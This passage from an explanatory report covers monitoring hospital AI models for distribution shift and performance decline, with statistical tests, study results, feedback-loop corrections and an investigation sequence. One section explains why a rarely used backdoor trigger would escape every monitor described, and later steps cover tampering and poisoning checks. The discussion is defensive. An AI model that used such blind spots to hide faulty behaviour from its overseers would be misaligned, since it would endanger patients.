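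Correcting for the number of inputs removes 99% of the false alarms, but the monitor then misses shifts between about 9 and 13 percentage points. Most hospitals would accept that trade-off. If three real changes occurred in a year and each caused one alarm, those three would be among about 1,663 alarms without the correction and about 21 with it. Also correcting for every day of the year would nearly eliminate false alarms but make the monitor much slower to react.

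The correction can also prevent a permutation test from ever raising an alarm. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is above the corrected cutoff of 0.00055. The hospital would need about 1,820 shuffles for an alarm to be possible.

The 1,660 alarms are daily alarms, not separate incidents. If a 14-day window moves forward one day at a time, consecutive windows share 13 days of patients, so a false alarm on Monday will probably recur on Tuesday. Related inputs, such as two measures of kidney function, also tend to raise false alarms together. Neither effect changes the expected total, but both make alarms arrive in clusters, which can look convincingly like a real event.

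Running one MMD test on all the inputs, or on the outputs, avoids multiplying the false alarms by 91. It gives about 18 false alarms a year at the 5% level and about four at the 1% level, but an alarm doesn't identify which input changed.

Sequential methods address the repetition over time. An ordinary test starts afresh each day, whereas a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries evidence forward. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which today's average prediction exceeds its usual value. The chart updates a running total:

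S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + z − 0.5)

CUSUM raises an alarm when S passes a limit such as 5. If predictions are one standard deviation too high every day, S rises by about 0.5 a day and reaches the limit in around ten days, even though no single day looks unusual. A one-day spike of three standard deviations adds 2.5 to S, which then falls back over the following days. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, detects predictions that are too low. Fernández-Narro and colleagues list CUSUM and the related Page-Hinkley test as particularly useful for monitoring data as it arrives.

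Newer sequential methods limit the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life, however often anyone checks it. One way to do this is to simulate a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets each day that the data have changed, at odds that are fair if they have not. If the data never change, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, so raising an alarm at 20 keeps the lifetime false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Mathematicians call the stake in such a fair game a martingale. Badea and colleagues describe WATCH, a method that uses martingales to adapt to mild changes and help diagnose serious ones. For hospitals that run many monitors at once, Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that limit the share of alarms that are false rather than the chance of any false alarm. That seems a better match for a team that can investigate a few alarms a month but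 not a few a day.

### Who receives the alarm

An alarm should go to someone who can find out what changed. If the monitor tracks images, that is probably the imaging department, which keeps the scanner's service log. If the model's predictions have shifted, the clinicians responsible for it also need to know, since they may have to warn their colleagues.

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) proposes making the manufacturer responsible for detecting shift. The manufacturer has the validation images and the engineers, and European law already makes it responsible for surveillance after sale, but it would need regular access to the hospital's images. A hospital that records its model's predictions can monitor them for shift without the manufacturer's help, using the predictions from its first months of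 use as the reference.

A classifier two-sample test can give the recipient specific images to inspect. Rabanser and colleagues suggest selecting the recent images that the classifier most confidently identifies as recent. A radiologist might see at once that they all carry a new marker or come from one badly positioned machine. The radiologist can also label these images, and if the deployed model gets many of them wrong, the shift may be harmful. But the model's accuracy on them will probably be lower than its overall accuracy, because they come from the least typical recent patients.

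### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues tested a complete monitor on health records from 143,049 patients in the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The monitored model estimates every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. To choose a detector, the team created artificial shifts by adding random noise to the records or swapping features. They tried combinations of data summaries and statistical tests, including Kolmogorov-Smirnov and classifier-based tests. The best combination was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) applied to the model's outputs.

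The team then applied this detector to real differences between patient groups and time periods. It detected shifts for patients under 65, with larger shifts at younger ages, and for patients who came from nursing homes or other hospitals. It detected none between men and women. It also detected a shift when the team applied a model from community hospitals to academic hospitals, but not the other way round.

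The length of the window can determine whether a shift is detected. When Subasri and colleagues compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, they found no shift. With a 14-day window that moved forward daily, they found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Pooling several months probably diluted a change that lasted a few weeks. The researchers chose 14 days because the average hospital stay was just under two weeks and because this window included enough patients without delaying detection too much.

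The detector found no shift after two of the hospitals switched to a high-sensitivity troponin test in February 2015, even though such an upgrade can make a model overestimate heart attacks. It did find shifts at another hospital after doctors changed how many BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots) tests they ordered.

The BNP and D-dimer changes also reduced the model's performance. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease and, after the D-dimer change, by 0.16 among patients with digestive disease. Losses of that size in one group can easily go unnoticed in a hospital-wide average.

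The troponin result is harder to interpret. Troponin is one of 91 inputs, and a model that predicts death from any cause may give it little weight. If so, the upgrade hardly affected the predictions and no alarm was needed. But a monitor that tracks only outputs would also miss a change that raised some patients' predicted risks and lowered others' by similar amounts. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the troponin column would almost certainly have detected the new assay, though it could not have shown whether the predictions were worse.

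The study replayed old records, although the team designed it to resemble live use and let alarms trigger model updates. The team also chose the detector using artificial shifts, which may not resemble those that hospitals encounter. The study mostly reports whether the detector found known changes, so it provides better evidence about missed shifts than about false alarms.

### How many images a monitor needs

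Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group near Toronto, and a classifier for 14 findings. They monitored a compressed version of each image, the classifier's outputs, or both together, and compared time windows using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC barely changed.

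To measure sensitivity, the team replaced part of a 4,000-image sample with X-rays from one group of patients and compared it with an unaltered sample of the same size. Replacing 5% of the images was enough for the combined monitor to detect the change when the added patients were aged 18 to 35, but it took 30% when they were over 65. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because young adults were originally only 6% of patients. Replacing 5% of the sample nearly doubled their share, to about 11%, whereas replacing 30% raised the share of older patients from 62% to 73%. Rarity can't fully explain the difference, though, because the monitor was more sensitive to extra inpatients, the most common type of patient, than to extra outpatients.

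Sample size made a large difference. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected an increase in male patients once the team had replaced 40% of the sample, which would bring the share of men to roughly 70% if about half the original patients were men. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when the team replaced half the sample. Yet the COVID-19 comparison also used 500 images per window and detected a shift, presumably because the pandemic changed both the lungs on the X-rays and the kinds of patients who came to hospital. Kore and colleagues report p-values, but not how often the monitor would detect a shift.

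Koch and colleagues measured detection rates using 130,486 retinal images from a US screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. In each experiment, the reference images came from the whole population and the recent images from a single subgroup. They repeated each test many times and counted how often it raised an alarm. The table compares a classifier two-sample test with a version of MMD whose kernel is a neural network. Both methods first trained on 1,000 images from each population, and the column headings give the number of additional images from each used for the test.

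| All recent images come from | Classifier test, 100 images | Classifier test, 500 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with another condition, such as cataract | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| One ethnic group | 84% | 93% | 35% | 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 81% | 100% | 15% | 42% |
| Women | 8% | 4% | 12% | 18% |

The false-alarm rate was set at 5%, so the classifier test was no better than chance at detecting a switch to women only. With 30,000 training images from each population, its detection rate rose to 79%. A hospital would rarely have that many images, and it could detect this shift much more easily by counting the patients' recorded sex. Image tests are more useful for properties that nobody records, such as image quality.

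These experiments involve extreme changes, since a clinic's patients rarely all shift to one subgroup. When Koch and colleagues made low-quality images only somewhat more common, detection rates dropped for all methods, though least for the classifier test. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's outputs were usually weaker, but they need no training images from the hospital. They also detected the patients with other conditions every time, even with only 100 images, probably because those conditions changed the model's predictions.

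Every recent image in these subgroup experiments could also have appeared in the reference data, so software that checks images one at a time for anything unusual would not flag them. Only comparing the recent images as a group with the reference data can show that, for example, the share of poor-quality images rose from 40% to 100%.

Subasri and colleagues preferred MMD on a model's outputs, while Koch and colleagues got the best results from a classifier trained on images. The type of data or the effort put into each test may explain the difference. When Koch and colleagues replaced their classifier with a small network, the detection rate for changes in image quality fell from 100% to 18% at 500 images. A hospital therefore has to use its own data to try the exact version of the test it plans to adopt, preferably on a past change whose date it knows, such as the replacement of a scanner.

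### Detectable shift and harmful shift

A shift is harmful if it worsens a stated measure of performance, so the same shift can be harmful by one measure but not by another. In the retinal study, the model detected 66% of the patients who needed referral. Among patients with other conditions, it detected 82% of those who needed referral, but its specificity fell from 98% to 96% and it graded disease severity less accurately. This shift, which was the easiest to detect, would therefore have reduced missed cases but increased false alarms. Dolin and colleagues use separate tests to determine whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than clinicians have agreed to tolerate.

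Badea and colleagues separated detection from harm by changing representations only in the directions that a network's final step ignores. Six such changes, in two public chest X-ray networks, left all 18 outputs the same to more than 12 decimal places. An MMD monitor flagged all six changes when applied to the representation and none when applied to the outputs. Both results were correct, but switching off the networks because of the representation alarms would have been unnecessary.

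The team then altered the X-ray images in 30 ways, including blur, rotation, noise and changes in brightness. Across both networks, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised an alarm in one or two of 30 tests, so false alarms don't explain the gap.

Badea and colleagues tested whether the size of a shift predicts the harm it causes. They fitted a simple formula that predicts the rise in Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome) from the size of the measured shift, then tested it on a different network and a type of image change it had not been fitted to. The change in average predicted probabilities worked best, with a typical error of 0.007. The representation measures did no better than always guessing the average harm, which gave an error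 of 0.015. For losses in AUROC, a representation measure had a slightly lower error than the alternatives, while the change in average probabilities did worse than always guessing the average loss.

Both networks fell below the study's quality threshold, an average AUROC of 0.75, scoring 0.733 and 0.714 on the outside images. The team kept them because the plan had no alternative. The six invisible changes would work on an excellent network too, because they follow from the arithmetic of the final step. The low scores do weaken the results about predicting harm, since a model that is already poor may respond differently to a bad image. The image changes were also artificial.

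The team repeated the experiment with two other networks, which scored 0.765 and 0.772. The representation monitor again flagged all six changes that left the outputs alone, and the output monitor again flagged none of them. This time, the representation monitor also missed all six changes designed to alter the outputs, while the output monitor caught the four largest, which had worsened the Brier score. Ordinary differences between patients can evidently hide a small shift in the direction that affects the outputs. A representation monitor can therefore miss harmful changes as well as flag harmless ones, so it is not simply a more cautious output monitor.

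Detection and harm can also coincide, as they did for the BNP and D-dimer changes in Toronto and the new diagnosis codes in Boston.

### Choosing a monitor

These results favour running at least two monitors, one on the inputs or their representation and one on the outputs. This adds little computing time. Once the network had processed a window of 200 images, each measure that Badea and colleagues tried took between 0.02 and 6 milliseconds to calculate.

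If only the representation monitor detects a change, staff should check the scanner settings, the image processing and the source of the images while the model stays in use. If the output monitor detects a change too, someone should review recent predictions and quickly obtain labels for a sample of patients. Badea and colleagues would not withdraw a model because of a representation alarm alone, and they advise checking actual performance in every case once the delayed labels arrive.

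An alarm for changes in the input data can be useful even when measured accuracy is steady. Hospitals often measure accuracy on a small set of labelled cases chosen to match their usual mix of patients. As Kore and colleagues point out, that set stops being representative when the mix changes, so measured accuracy may stay the same while real accuracy falls.

The outputs need to be checked before monitoring starts. Seven of the 18 outputs in the public networks, including those for fibrosis and hernia, were the same for every image, so a monitor that tracked only one of these seven would never raise an alarm.

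### Language models in the clinic

The evidence so far covers models that predict a probability or a category. Dolin and colleagues exclude language models from their proposals, and Kore and colleagues say their results still need testing on text. The detection rates above may not hold for a chatbot or for software that drafts clinical notes.

Some language models have simple outputs. If a hospital uses one to sort referrals into urgent, routine and rejected, it can compare each category's share from month to month, as it would for any classifier. Black-box shift estimation could also work, provided staff have measured how often the model confuses the categories.

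Shift is harder to detect in free text. A separate network can turn each prompt or answer into a list of numbers, and MMD or a classifier test can then compare the lists from two different months. This would probably detect a new specialty starting to use the tool, or answers suddenly becoming much longer. But staff change how they phrase their requests as they get used to a tool, which would cause alarms unrelated to patients or the model.

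A vendor's update is easier to isolate. The hospital can submit the same set of prompts every week and compare the answers. Since the prompts never change, any lasting difference must come from the model or its settings. The hospital first has to measure how much the answers vary without an update.

The greatest weakness of detecting shift by comparing representations is that it can miss small changes in wording that matter medically. A note recommending 5 mg of a drug may have almost the same representation as an otherwise identical note recommending 50 mg. To catch errors like that, a hospital would do better to extract the doses and compare them with a formulary than to rely on a test for shift.

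## Monitoring performance when outcomes are late, few or altered by the model

A model may predict as well as before even when the data have changed, so a hospital needs outcome labels to check its performance. These labels arrive late and for few patients, and when staff act on the model's alerts, the labels partly reflect what the staff did.

### Testing for a fall that matters

Dolin and colleagues frame the question as a choice between two hypotheses. Write M₀ for the model's performance before deployment, M₁ for its performance now, and τ for the largest fall the hospital will tolerate:

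H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The hospital keeps the null hypothesis H₀ until the labels make it implausible. Alternatively, it can test only whether M₁ is below a fixed minimum, without comparing it to the baseline, which suits a model that is required to meet such a minimum.

A test for degradation has to allow for chance variation in the measured score. Guan and colleagues give a simpler rule, which counts a model as degraded whenever its measured score falls more than a set amount below its validation value. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80%, the allowed drop is 5 percentage points and the hospital sees 30 patients with the condition each month. Even if nothing has changed, the measured sensitivity will fall below 75% and trigger the rule in about one month in four.

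Dolin and colleagues say that τ should reflect a clinically meaningful drop, and leave its value to be chosen for each application. One way to choose it is to convert percentage points into patients. A hospital that runs the model on 50 patients a day, 2% of whom have the condition, sees 365 patients with the condition a year. A τ of 5 points allows up to 18 extra missed patients a year. That may be tolerable if a radiologist reads every image within the hour, but far too many if the model determines which images are read first. Clinicians should set τ before anyone has seen the results, because once they know how far performance has fallen, they can easily choose a tolerance that permits it.

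The best performance measure depends on which error causes harm. Accuracy is a poor choice because a model that never flags anyone is right for 98% of these patients. Sensitivity falls when the model misses more of the patients who have the condition. Positive predictive value falls when a larger share of alerts are false, which can also happen because the condition has become rarer. Both are proportions, so the binomial distribution gives their margins of error. The F1 score combines the two but doesn't follow a simple distribution, so Dolin and colleagues recommend estimating its uncertainty by recalculating it on many random resamples of the patients.

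### How many patients the test needs

To detect a fall in a proportion from p₀ to p₁, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall, a one-sided test needs roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, n is 109, counting only patients who have the condition. The hospital above sees one such patient a day, so the test takes 109 days plus the wait for the last labels. Over those 109 days, the worse model misses about 11 more patients than the old one would have.

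Specificity is much quicker to check, because 49 of the 50 daily patients don't have the condition. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% requires about 250 of these patients, which takes about five days.

The figure of 109 is also optimistic, because it assumes the 80% baseline is known exactly. If the hospital estimated the baseline from an earlier sample of the same size, it needs about 230 patients with the condition in each period. Setting τ to 5 points spares staff trivial alarms but also delays serious ones. With a known baseline of 80%, the test then has to show that sensitivity is below 75%, and detecting a true fall to 70% takes about 480 patients with the condition, or 16 months.

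Small groups of patients fare worst. The table assumes that the condition is equally common in every group.

| Group's share of all patients | Time to collect 109 patients with the condition |
|---|---|
| 100% | 109 days |
| 50% | 7 months |
| 10% | 3 years |
| 2% | 15 years |

If the hospital tests ten groups separately and applies the Bonferroni correction, each group needs about 200 patients with the condition instead of 109. A group that makes up a tenth of the total would take five and a half years to reach that number. In one year it would supply about 36, enough to reliably detect only a drop in sensitivity from 80% to about 62% or lower. For most minorities in most hospitals, a finding of "no significant decline" is therefore weak evidence that performance has held up. Pooling results from several hospitals that use the same model would help if the model is failing in the same way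 at each.

Dolin and colleagues propose searching for the group, above some minimum size, in which the model's performance has fallen most, though they list this as an open problem. A search of hundreds of groups will find one in which the model did badly by chance, so the result needs confirming on new patients. They also describe a test that compares the joint distribution of the inputs and a marker for whether each prediction was correct. It can detect errors shifting into one group while average performance stays the same, but it still needs labels.

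### Adding up evidence with a CUSUM chart

A fixed-size test gives its answer only at the end. The CUSUM chart, which can track a model's average prediction from day to day, can also track its hits and misses. After each patient who turns out to have the condition, the hospital updates a running total:

S_new = max(0, S_old + 0.75 − c)

where c is 1 if the model flagged the patient and 0 if it missed them. The value 0.75 lies halfway between the acceptable sensitivity of 80% and the unacceptable 70%. A miss therefore adds 0.75 and a correct flag subtracts 0.25, but the total never goes below zero. Here is a run of ten patients:

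| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | flagged | missed | flagged | flagged | missed | missed | flagged | missed | flagged | missed |
| S | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.75 |

A model with 80% sensitivity will miss five or more of ten patients with the condition about 3% of the time. If the alarm sounds when S reaches 5, a model that stays at 80% will cause a false alarm about once every 555 patients with the condition, or every 18 months. A model that has dropped to 70% will set off the alarm after about 70 such patients on average, though the wait could be much longer. Lowering the limit detects a drop sooner but causes more false alarms.

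In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) build charts of this kind for positive and negative predictive value. The total is the largest sum over all possible starting dates, so nobody has to guess when the decline began.

### Monitoring calibration

Staff should monitor calibration separately from AUROC, because in the long follow-up studies the predicted probabilities drifted while AUROC held steady. The simplest check compares the total number of predicted events with the number observed. If the predicted risks of 1,000 patients add up to 50 deaths and 35 occur, the shortfall of 15 is suspicious, because the count would vary by only about 7 (one standard deviation) if the risks were right. However, the totals can match even when the predictions are poor. For example, a model might predict 20 deaths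 among low-risk patients and 30 among high-risk patients when the true counts are 30 and 20. Staff should therefore compare predicted and observed deaths within bands of risk.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, monitor calibration with a CUSUM chart that accumulates the gaps between outcomes and predicted risks. To set the alarm limit, the software simulates outcomes many times as if the calibration had not changed and records how high the chart climbs by chance. The method needs a substantial amount of trustworthy data at the start. With too little, the false-alarm rate in their simulations rose above the intended 10%.

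The chart was tested on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. When the model was left unchanged, the chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. With continual retraining, the model adapted and stayed well calibrated. Retraining also delays alarms, because the updates undo some of the shift's effect while evidence is still accumulating. In a simulated large shift, it delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. In a small shift, fewer than half of the runs produced an alarm, often because the updates had already restored calibration.

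### Choosing which cases to label

When reviewers can't label every case, reviewing a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the model's performance but wastes most of the effort on patients without the condition. At 2% prevalence, a random sample of 100 patients includes about two who have it.

Reviewing only the flagged patients is efficient and gives the positive predictive value, but it cannot measure sensitivity because none of the missed patients are reviewed. Ordinary care creates the same bias when flagged patients are tested more often. Suppose the model flags 24 of 30 patients with pneumonia. If every flagged patient gets a CT scan but only one of the six missed patients does, the records show 24 of 25 pneumonias caught, a sensitivity of 96% instead of 80%. Statisticians call this verification bias and were studying it in diagnostic tests long before anyone used AI.

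A compromise is to review all flagged patients and a random sample of the rest, weighting each sampled patient by the number of patients they represent. This is sound in principle, but the estimates are unstable at low prevalence. In a month with 1,500 patients, the example classifier (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) flags 171 and leaves 1,329, six of whom have the condition. If reviewers read 100 of the 1,329, each one represents about 13. Finding no missed patients gives an estimated sensitivity of 100%, and finding one gives 64%. The estimate would take several months of reviews to stabilize.

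Reviewers can do better by sampling more heavily among patients whose scores fall just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the cases about which the model is most uncertain, such as those on which several models disagree. Accuracy on these cases is lower than overall accuracy, so the weights are needed to estimate the overall figure, and they work only if every patient has some chance of selection. Reviewers who look only at borderline scores will almost never select a patient whom the model missed with a score far below the threshold.

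Another option is to use a label that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues warn that the link between such a substitute and the real outcome can weaken over time. A hospital that uses a substitute should keep checking it against the outcome it replaces.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its predicted probabilities are enough to estimate its performance without outcome labels. The average probability among flagged patients estimates the positive predictive value, and the average among the other patients estimates the proportion of them who are missed cases. Suppose the model flags 114 of 1,000 patients with an average probability of 14%, and gives the remaining 886 an average of 0.45%. The expected result is about 16 correct alerts and 4 missed cases, for an estimated sensitivity of 80%.

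The second average is the weak point of this estimate. If the true risk among unflagged patients is 1% instead of 0.45%, the model has missed about nine patients and its sensitivity is 64%. A calibration error of about half a percentage point, far too small for anyone to notice on a ward, therefore changes the sensitivity by 16 percentage points.

Other methods use labelled validation data to correct the confidence scores. One method sets a confidence cutoff so that the share of validation images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. If the model was 90% accurate, 90% of the validation images lie above the cutoff. If 84% of this month's images do, the estimated accuracy is 84%. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, extended this to the whole confusion matrix, the counts of true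 and false positives and negatives. They set separate cutoffs for positive and negative predictions to estimate the positive and negative predictive values, then calculated sensitivity and specificity from the estimated counts.

They trained classifiers for three chest conditions on each of three public X-ray collections, then tested each classifier on its own collection and on the other two. Estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on the classifier's own collection and about 5 points on the others. Averaging the probabilities gave poor estimates of sensitivity and worse estimates of positive predictive value, while the method with two cutoffs did best overall. Estimates that are off by 5 points can reveal a very large drop in performance, but they are too imprecise to enforce a tolerance of 5 points.

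Flühmann and colleagues then simulated a hospital-style shortcut by adding white bars to the sides of some X-rays, so that the bars usually appeared with fluid around the lungs. They trained a model on those images and removed that association in the test set. The estimated performance fell by less than the true performance, so the model looked better than it was. Changes in prevalence caused more problems. When they moved prevalence away from the original 38%, every method failed on some measures. Methods that estimated sensitivity and specificity well were wrong about positive predictive value, and vice versa. They recommend running a shift detector alongside these methods.

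Rare diseases add a further difficulty, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct the confidence separately for each class. Across three classification tasks, this cut the average estimation error only from 6.6 to 5.8 points for accuracy, but from 20 to 15 for sensitivity and from 9 to 6 for AUROC. An average error of 15 points could still easily hide a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Combining several confidence scores improved the estimates further. Of the 197 shifts tested, 190 were artificial corruptions of everyday pictures and seven were real skin-lesion collections from other institutions.

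For tables of patient data, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, adapt the calibration to the new patients. Kivimäki (2025), in *Confidence-based monitoring*, sets out the steps. A classifier like the one in a two-sample test estimates the probability h that a patient is recent, and this gives each reference patient a weight:

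w = (number of reference patients / number of recent patients) × h / (1 − h)

If the reference and recent groups are the same size, a reference patient who looks 75% likely to be recent gets a weight of 3. The software recalibrates the model on the weighted reference patients, whose outcomes are known, and then averages the new probabilities. The method outperformed rival methods on more than 900 combinations of dataset and model, but all the data came from the US census, so its value on hospital records has not been shown. It also needs reference patients who resemble the new ones, so weighting cannot correct for the change if a clinic starts treating children and the reference group has none.

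A second model can also learn to predict the first model's errors. Badea and colleagues trained such a predictor on the outputs of their two main chest X-ray networks, and it explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images. They say this is too weak for a fair test of the idea. The best way to defend the idea is probably with more labelled data. When they repeated the experiment with two other networks, tracking the change in average probability predicted the rise in Brier score with about half the error of the learned predictor.

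All of these methods assume that the relation between inputs and outcome has stayed the same, or at least that the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) explains why confidence may not fall. A network's probabilities reflect how much the classes overlap in familiar data, but they are a poor guide to whether the network has seen a given kind of image before. Concept drift is worse because it can leave the probabilities unchanged. An estimated positive predictive value of 30% stays at 30% even if a new treatment has cut the true value to 15%. Kivimäki states that the weighted method has no guarantee under concept drift. Label-free estimates are best used to decide when to obtain labels.

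### When an alert prevents the event it predicted

Even prompt and complete labels can mislead once staff act on a model's predictions. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. The model flags 170 patients, including 80 of those 100, and staff treat everyone it flags. The table shows what the records then contain.

| | No treatment | Treatment prevents half of the events | Treatment prevents 90% |
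|---|---|---|---|
| Events among the 170 flagged patients | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Events among the 830 others | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 47% | 24% | 5% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 29% |

The model makes the same predictions in every column. When an alert leads to treatment that saves a patient, it is counted as a false alert because the predicted outcome didn't happen. The model's measured performance therefore falls as its alerts save more patients, and a hospital that relied on the last column would switch the model off when it was helping most.

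Models alter the outcomes used to evaluate them mostly when they predict future events. Treating a patient after an X-ray doesn't change whether the X-ray showed pneumonia, but it can prevent an event that a model predicted. Feng and colleagues (2022) give the example of TREWS, which estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care. Its alerts led doctors to order antibiotics sooner, and its use was associated with lower mortality, so records collected after its deployment understate that risk.

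The bias can also make a model look better than it is. If a hospital calculates negative predictive value only among patients left on standard care, the result will be too high because it excludes patients who looked ill enough to treat. Feng and colleagues (2023) mention that emergency staff may also be more willing to readmit a patient the model has already classified as high-risk, which makes the prediction come true.

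### Withheld alerts and statistical corrections

The cleanest remedy is to hide the alerts for a random share of patients and evaluate the model on those patients. If alerts are hidden for 100 of the 1,000 patients, the model flags about 17 of the 100. Eight of those 17 deteriorate, which gives the correct positive predictive value of 47%.

Hiding the model's output for a tenth of patients can mean that some of them miss treatment that would have helped. At the hospital with one case a day, that tenth would include 109 cases in three years. If sensitivity is still 80%, the model would have flagged 87 of them, and a treatment that works half the time would have kept about 44 from deteriorating. It is hard to defend letting them deteriorate to measure a model that works. Feng and colleagues (2022) mention withholding recommendations only where it is deemed ethical.

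The objection to withholding alerts at random is weaker when nobody knows whether the alerts help. Needless antibiotics also cause harm, and a patient without an alert still gets ordinary care. A hospital could therefore withhold alerts during the first months of use, or only for patients close to the threshold, who have the least to gain. The second option would provide little information about the patients at highest risk. Once a good trial has shown that the alerts save lives, random withholding seems very hard to justify.

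Causal adjustment is meant to give the same answer using ordinary records. Doctors don't treat every flagged patient, and the untreated ones show what happens without treatment. If doctors treat 80% of one kind of patient, each untreated patient of that kind gets a weight of five, representing themselves and four who were treated. This works only if some patients of every kind go untreated and the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. If a nurse's remark that someone "looks grey" decides who gets antibiotics, and nobody writes it down, the weights are wrong. The more accurate the model, the fewer high-risk patients go untreated, until the whole estimate depends on a handful of untreated patients.

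Monitoring calibration among untreated patients avoids the need for weights. Suppose 25% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% deteriorate, because doctors pick out the sicker ones for treatment. As long as that selection stays the same, a later rise from 25% to 35% indicates a real change in risk. Feng and colleagues (2022) show that this works if either the selection bias is constant or the records explain the treatment decisions. It works less well when doctors follow the model closely. In simulations where doctors treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50%, a shift concentrated in high-risk patients took much longer to detect, because hardly any of those patients went untreated.

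The 2023 simulations compared six corrected monitors with one that ignored treatment. The uncorrected monitor was the fastest when risk rose for everyone, but that was because its score had already dropped at launch. It was among the slowest in some other settings. The best corrected approach checked whether predicted risks were too extreme in any of several groups. Randomizing treatment sped up detection in some settings and slowed it in others, which weakens the case for withholding alerts. These results come from simulated patients, and the corrections still need testing on a live hospital model.

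Process measures do not depend on patient outcomes. Dolin and colleagues advise tracking treatment patterns, workflow delays and patient outcomes alongside the model's scores. A hospital might count how often an alert leads to an examination within an hour, or have a clinician judge from the notes whether the patient was already deteriorating when the alert sounded. The clinician can judge an alert justified even if the patient recovered. A steady response rate does not show that the alerts are still good, because staff may keep responding to bad ones.

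### Why a rare trigger stays hidden

A backdoor that an attacker uses on one patient a month would escape all of these monitors. At a hospital with 30 true cases a month, one forced miss lowers sensitivity from 80% to about 77%. A test with a tolerance of 5 points isn't designed to detect a fall that small. With no tolerance, the test would need more than 1,400 patients with the condition to detect it, which would take about four years.

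A backdoor that makes one prediction in 1,500 wrong barely changes calibration. It may even slightly improve confidence-based performance estimates, because the model can return "no finding" with near certainty, and the software counts such a prediction as almost sure to be right. Reviewers who select uncertain cases will miss the error for the same reason. A random review of 100 unflagged patients a month has less than a one in ten chance of including the affected patient, and if it does, the reviewer sees one more missed pneumonia among several. Performance monitoring detects errors that accumulate, so finding a rare trigger depends on searching the model and its training data for it.

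## From alarm to cause to repair

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what changed or how to fix it. A model retrained on mislabelled or poisoned records will learn the same fault again, although retraining is tempting because staff can start it at once. Guan and colleagues compare correcting a model without finding the cause to treating a patient without a diagnosis.

### The order of investigation

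A hospital can work through seven steps:

1. Confirm the alarm on new patients or with a second measure, and check that the outcome labels behind it are right.
2. Limit harm to patients, for example by having a radiologist read the affected group's images without relying on the model.
3. Copy the live model, its earlier versions, the training data, recent inputs and predictions, and the access logs to storage that ordinary accounts cannot change.
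4. Rule out a software or data-feed fault. If the live system gives a stored image a different score from the one it gave at release, the software or its settings have changed.
5. Locate the change by comparing results across sites, devices, weeks and patient groups.
6. Have clinicians label a sample of affected cases without seeing the model's prediction or the original label.
7. Test for tampering by comparing records with old backups, reading the access logs and running poison detectors.

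Limiting harm comes early because the model is still in use, and if the possible harm is serious, it can start before the problem is confirmed. Evidence has to be preserved before any repair, since a repair changes the system and old logs expire. The remaining steps are ordered roughly from quick checks for common faults to slow checks for rare ones. Replaying stored images may take an hour, while a panel could need weeks to read several hundred X-rays. Each step also narrows what the next one has to examine. A poison detector is far more useful on a few thousand images from one suspicious source than on the whole archive.

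Rotalinti and colleagues propose a shorter sequence: checking whether performance has fallen, then looking for changes in patients or measurements, then reviewing how staff assign labels. This sequence ranks likely causes but doesn't prove any of them, and it has no step for detecting tampering.

The urgency of the response depends on how fast and how large the change is. A sudden, large change in a diagnostic or triage model may justify suspending it, while a small change over several years may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. Urgency also depends on the kind of error, since a loss of sensitivity means missed diagnoses, which are usually more urgent than extra false alarms.

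Some findings justify doing the security check first. Examples are a file that no longer matches its stored hash, an account that changed many labels without instructions to do so, errors that occur only on images with an odd mark, and a vendor's report of a break-in. After such a finding, an accident is no longer the likelier explanation, and an intruder may still have access. The hospital should first cut off write access to the training data and postpone any retraining. It should also tell few people about the investigation, because an insider who hears of it could delete evidence. Worse results in one patient group are not enough on their own to justify doing the security check first, since ordinary bias causes them far more often than poisoning does.

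### An invented case: one group's sensitivity falls

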